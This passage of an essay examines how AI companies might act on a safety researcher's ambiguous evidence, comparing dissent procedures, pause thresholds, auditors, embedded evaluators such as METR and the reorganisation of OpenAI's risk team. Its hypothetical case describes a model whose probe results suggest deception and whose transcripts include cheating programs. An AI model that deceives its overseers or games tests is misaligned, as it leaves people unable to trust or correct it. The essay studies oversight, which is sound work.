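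Half an hour is also too short to investigate anything ambiguous, so in practice the rule means "pause unless the alarm is obviously false". That is reasonable if alarms are rare. If staff have to stop expensive runs several times a week, and colleagues complain each time, they will be tempted to dismiss ambiguous alarms as obviously false. A company could discourage this by recording every dismissed alarm and having someone else recheck a sample.

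Who can restart the work matters just as much. In July OpenAI resumed its cyber tests without understanding what the agents were doing. In the incident report, OpenAI promises to clarify who approves a restart. In August it was still building tools to let responders halt every test of a given type at once.

### Dissent that somebody has to answer

A researcher may have evidence that no threshold or alarm was designed to catch. Some organisations let her put it in writing and require a senior person to reply.

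The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has a procedure for handling dissent, called a differing professional opinion. An employee who disagrees with an established staff position files a written statement. A small panel of people who weren't involved in the decision reviews the statement, and the employee can suggest names for one of its seats. A senior manager then decides and gives reasons, and the employee can appeal.

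Michael Peck, a former senior resident inspector at California's Diablo Canyon nuclear plant, used the process in 2013. He argued that the plant should not operate until its owner had shown it could withstand earthquakes on nearby faults that newer research had reassessed. The panel disagreed, and the agency rejected his appeal in September 2014. Unlike Boisjoly, Peck got a detailed answer from people who understood the subject. But the process took more than a year, and in that time an AI company would have replaced the model in question several times.

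The procedures NASA adopted after *Columbia* worked faster. The accident board wanted engineers to have authority that didn't depend on the shuttle programme's budget or schedule. NASA gave its engineering and safety chiefs a line of authority outside the programme, and wrote rules that let anyone record a serious disagreement and take it to the next level of management. In June 2006 the chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and the head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, both recommended against launching *Discovery*, because foam could still come off part of the fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, heard them and decided to launch. Scolese and O'Connor recorded their objections but didn't appeal, because the crew could have sheltered on the space station if foam had damaged the shuttle. *Discovery* flew safely that July.

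The safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right, because a risky launch can succeed by luck. But he knew who objected and why, whereas the director of the centre responsible for *Challenger*'s boosters never learned that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers had opposed the launch.

The dissenters lost in both examples. That isn't a fault in itself, because upholding every objection would give each employee a veto. But if dissent never changes a decision, the process might be a polite way of wearing people down. A company could dispel that suspicion by publishing how often dissent has changed its decisions.

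OpenAI's procedure assigns someone to write the dissent. This spares people the risk of volunteering, which helps because managers tend to give lower ratings to employees who challenge them. But the assigned critic may not care much or may never have heard of the researcher's probe, so the researcher would need a right to contribute. Anthropic asks staff for comments on its Risk Reports and sends the comments to the executives who approve the reports, and later to the board and the Trust. Its policy doesn't oblige anyone to answer them.

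### A probe alarm on Saturday

Suppose the researcher gets her result on Saturday, and the model is due to reach the company's engineers on Monday. Without a special procedure, her managers deploy the model on time.

Now suppose the company had set a threshold a month earlier. Reviewers took transcripts from an earlier version of the same model, checked by hand that its reports were honest, and measured how often the probe fired on them. Everyone agreed that if the probe fired more than twice as often on the final model, the company would delay deployment by two weeks and give the researcher computing time for a second probe.

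If the probe's measured false-alarm rate was 1%, the limit is 20 high scores in 1,000 transcripts. The researcher has 40, so the company delays the release, whether or not anyone believes her. An honest model would exceed the limit by chance less than one time in 500, provided that the alarms are independent. If the measured rate was 4%, the limit is 80 and the company releases the model on Monday. That would be a fair response to the probe results. But a dozen of the transcripts contain programs that cheated, and the threshold doesn't count them because nobody thought to set a limit for cheating.

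A dissent procedure would make the researcher's evidence count. On Saturday she writes a page giving her 25% estimate and describing the tasks that would distinguish between her two explanations, and she attaches the programs. Her managers must reply in writing by Sunday evening. Three senior leaders read both documents, and any of them can stop the deployment, as in OpenAI's rules for training.

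If each leader has a 20% chance of using the veto, one leader deciding alone would let the model through 80% of the time, and three deciding independently would let it through 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The true figure for three leaders lies somewhere in between, because they work together and read the same two documents. thezvi would also give a veto to the board and members of the technical staff, to avoid concentrating it at one level of management. Each extra veto makes the company more likely to hold back a harmless model.

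A leader who won't veto might still notice that the managers have offered only logging in their reply, and ask them to keep the model on an isolated machine for two weeks. But if all three leaders agree with the researcher's manager that a halt would prevent only 2% of the loss, the model will still reach the engineers on Monday, though the company will at least have the leaders' reasons on file.

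A company could easily have both the threshold and the written dissent. The threshold changes the outcome whatever the leaders think at the time, but only for evidence that someone foresaw. The dissent covers evidence that no one foresaw, though its effect depends on who reads it.

### Auditors who report to the board

Internal auditors check whether a company follows its own rules. In many companies they report to a committee of the board, so that the managers they check can't suppress what they find.

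Internal procedures can be very effective. In 2002 Cynthia Cooper, the head of internal audit at the American telecoms company WorldCom, found that the company had hidden billions of dollars of expenses. The finance chief, Scott Sullivan, asked her to delay the audit. She took the matter to the chair of the board's audit committee, and the board fired Sullivan that June. But Cooper could prove her case from the accounts, while safety researchers have no comparable record showing whether a model is deceptive.

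An auditor would be more useful to our researcher if the company had sidelined her. With access to the records, the auditor could compare how long she waited for computing time with how long everyone else did, or check whether her memo reached the people it should have. This kind of comparison may be the only way to show that she was sidelined.

Anthropic says it will commission an outside review about once a year. Under its policy, the review will cover whether the company followed the main procedures, not "substantive outcomes". Staff can choose who receives their report of a possible breach, and one option is an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer. The board gets a quarterly summary of these reports, whether or not the company substantiated them. Under OpenAI's safety-case guidelines, auditors would get enough access to check the claims in each safety case.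 These are sensible ways to catch a company that breaks its rules, but the managers in the invented case didn't break any.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic carried out its pledge in October by giving six METR employees office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover.

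In October, OpenAI said it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

An embedded evaluator could solve the main problem with legislators, journalists and hotlines, which is that they can't examine the model. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. A researcher there could ask METR for a second opinion on her transcripts without leaking anything. METR can't stop a model's release, but her managers would know that it might later publish an account of what they did.

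This works only if employees dare to speak to the evaluators. Two of the three researchers OpenAI fired in October believe they lost their jobs over how they communicated with outside evaluators. One of them, Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones. OpenAI disputes his account, but even an unfounded fear could keep employees from speaking to an evaluator.

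The evaluators' independence is also in doubt. The companies choose who reviews them, and NDTV reported that both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. Anthropic puts its evaluators in three tiers, and only METR is in the highest. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that nobody had worked out who would pay for such work.

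Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners that regulators station in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs replied, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of examiners and that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He is probably right about auditing a whole lab, but the researcher only needs them to review 40 transcripts, which six people could do if she tells them where to look.

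### Where should the people who judge risk sit?

OpenAI's Preparedness team assessed whether the company's models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, within weeks of the Hugging Face break-in, and had divided its work among existing teams. An OpenAI spokesperson told TNW (*OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*, 2026) that the company had not disbanded the team and that it had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The two accounts differ mainly over whether people now working in separate groups are still a team.

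The argument against the change is that nobody in the new structure has an overview of all the risks. A specialist in biological risk who works in a product group may also find it harder to object to that group's launch. And no one may be responsible for some warnings. The three subjects OpenAI named match the categories it formally tracks. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists those categories but includes deliberate underperformance and the undermining of safeguards only as research topics. The researcher's transcripts suggest deception, which isn't obviously a matter for the cybersecurity lead or the biology lead. If there were still a single team, she would at least have known where to send them.

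The argument for OpenAI's restructuring is that people can file warnings with a central team and then forget them. The team's members assess models that other people build, so they may hear about an odd result late or not at all. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the restructuring would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. OpenAI's leaders had missed the agents' message board, so the company did need a better connection between the people who notice warning signs and the people who make decisions.

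OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra about two months later, which gives the integration argument some support. But that model was also a worse product, and thezvi notes that Altman described the decision as part of the normal course of business. The argument would face a harder test if a probe flagged a model that customers would love.

The two arguments concern different jobs, and a company could satisfy both. The people who run the tests benefit from sitting beside the engineers, where they can see logs early and ask what a strange result means. Neither the person who can delay the model nor the person who writes the researcher's performance review should have the same boss as the person who has to ship the model.

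### Which procedures need willing leaders?

An executive who doesn't want to hear a warning can follow these procedures and still ignore it, by approving a thin safety case or answering a dissent in two sentences. The procedures help most when leaders would listen if the evidence reached them in a clear form, which may have been true at OpenAI in early July. They would have helped much less for the two employees whose emails about monitoring did reach the executives.

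Other procedures can work even if a leader opposes them when the decision is made. An automatic pause takes effect before anyone argues about release dates. A head of safety with a personal veto can use it even when every other executive wants to go ahead, and METR can publish its findings whether or not Anthropic likes them. An agreed threshold can also work against a leader's wishes, as long as the company sticks to it.

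Leaders still choose who holds the veto and which evaluators to invite, and they can rewrite a threshold, so every one of these procedures needs a willing leader at some point. But a chief executive who takes the risk seriously during a calm period can set up a rule that is awkward to abandon in a crisis, because people would notice if a colleague were replaced or a published promise broken. Anthropic removed its pause pledge in a published revision that explained its reasons, and drew considerable criticism. It would have found this much harder to do over a single weekend.

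Employees can also give leaders a reason to listen. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that the best researchers have great leverage over their employers because they are so scarce. Brockman dropped a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some of these researchers had criticised, and staff say they helped move OpenAI towards supporting regulation. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives have to prioritise safety to keep such people. But only a small elite has this leverage, and OpenAI fired three safety researchers the day before the article appeared. An interpretability researcher who has one ambiguous probe result and could soon be replaced needs a written procedure more than the elite do.
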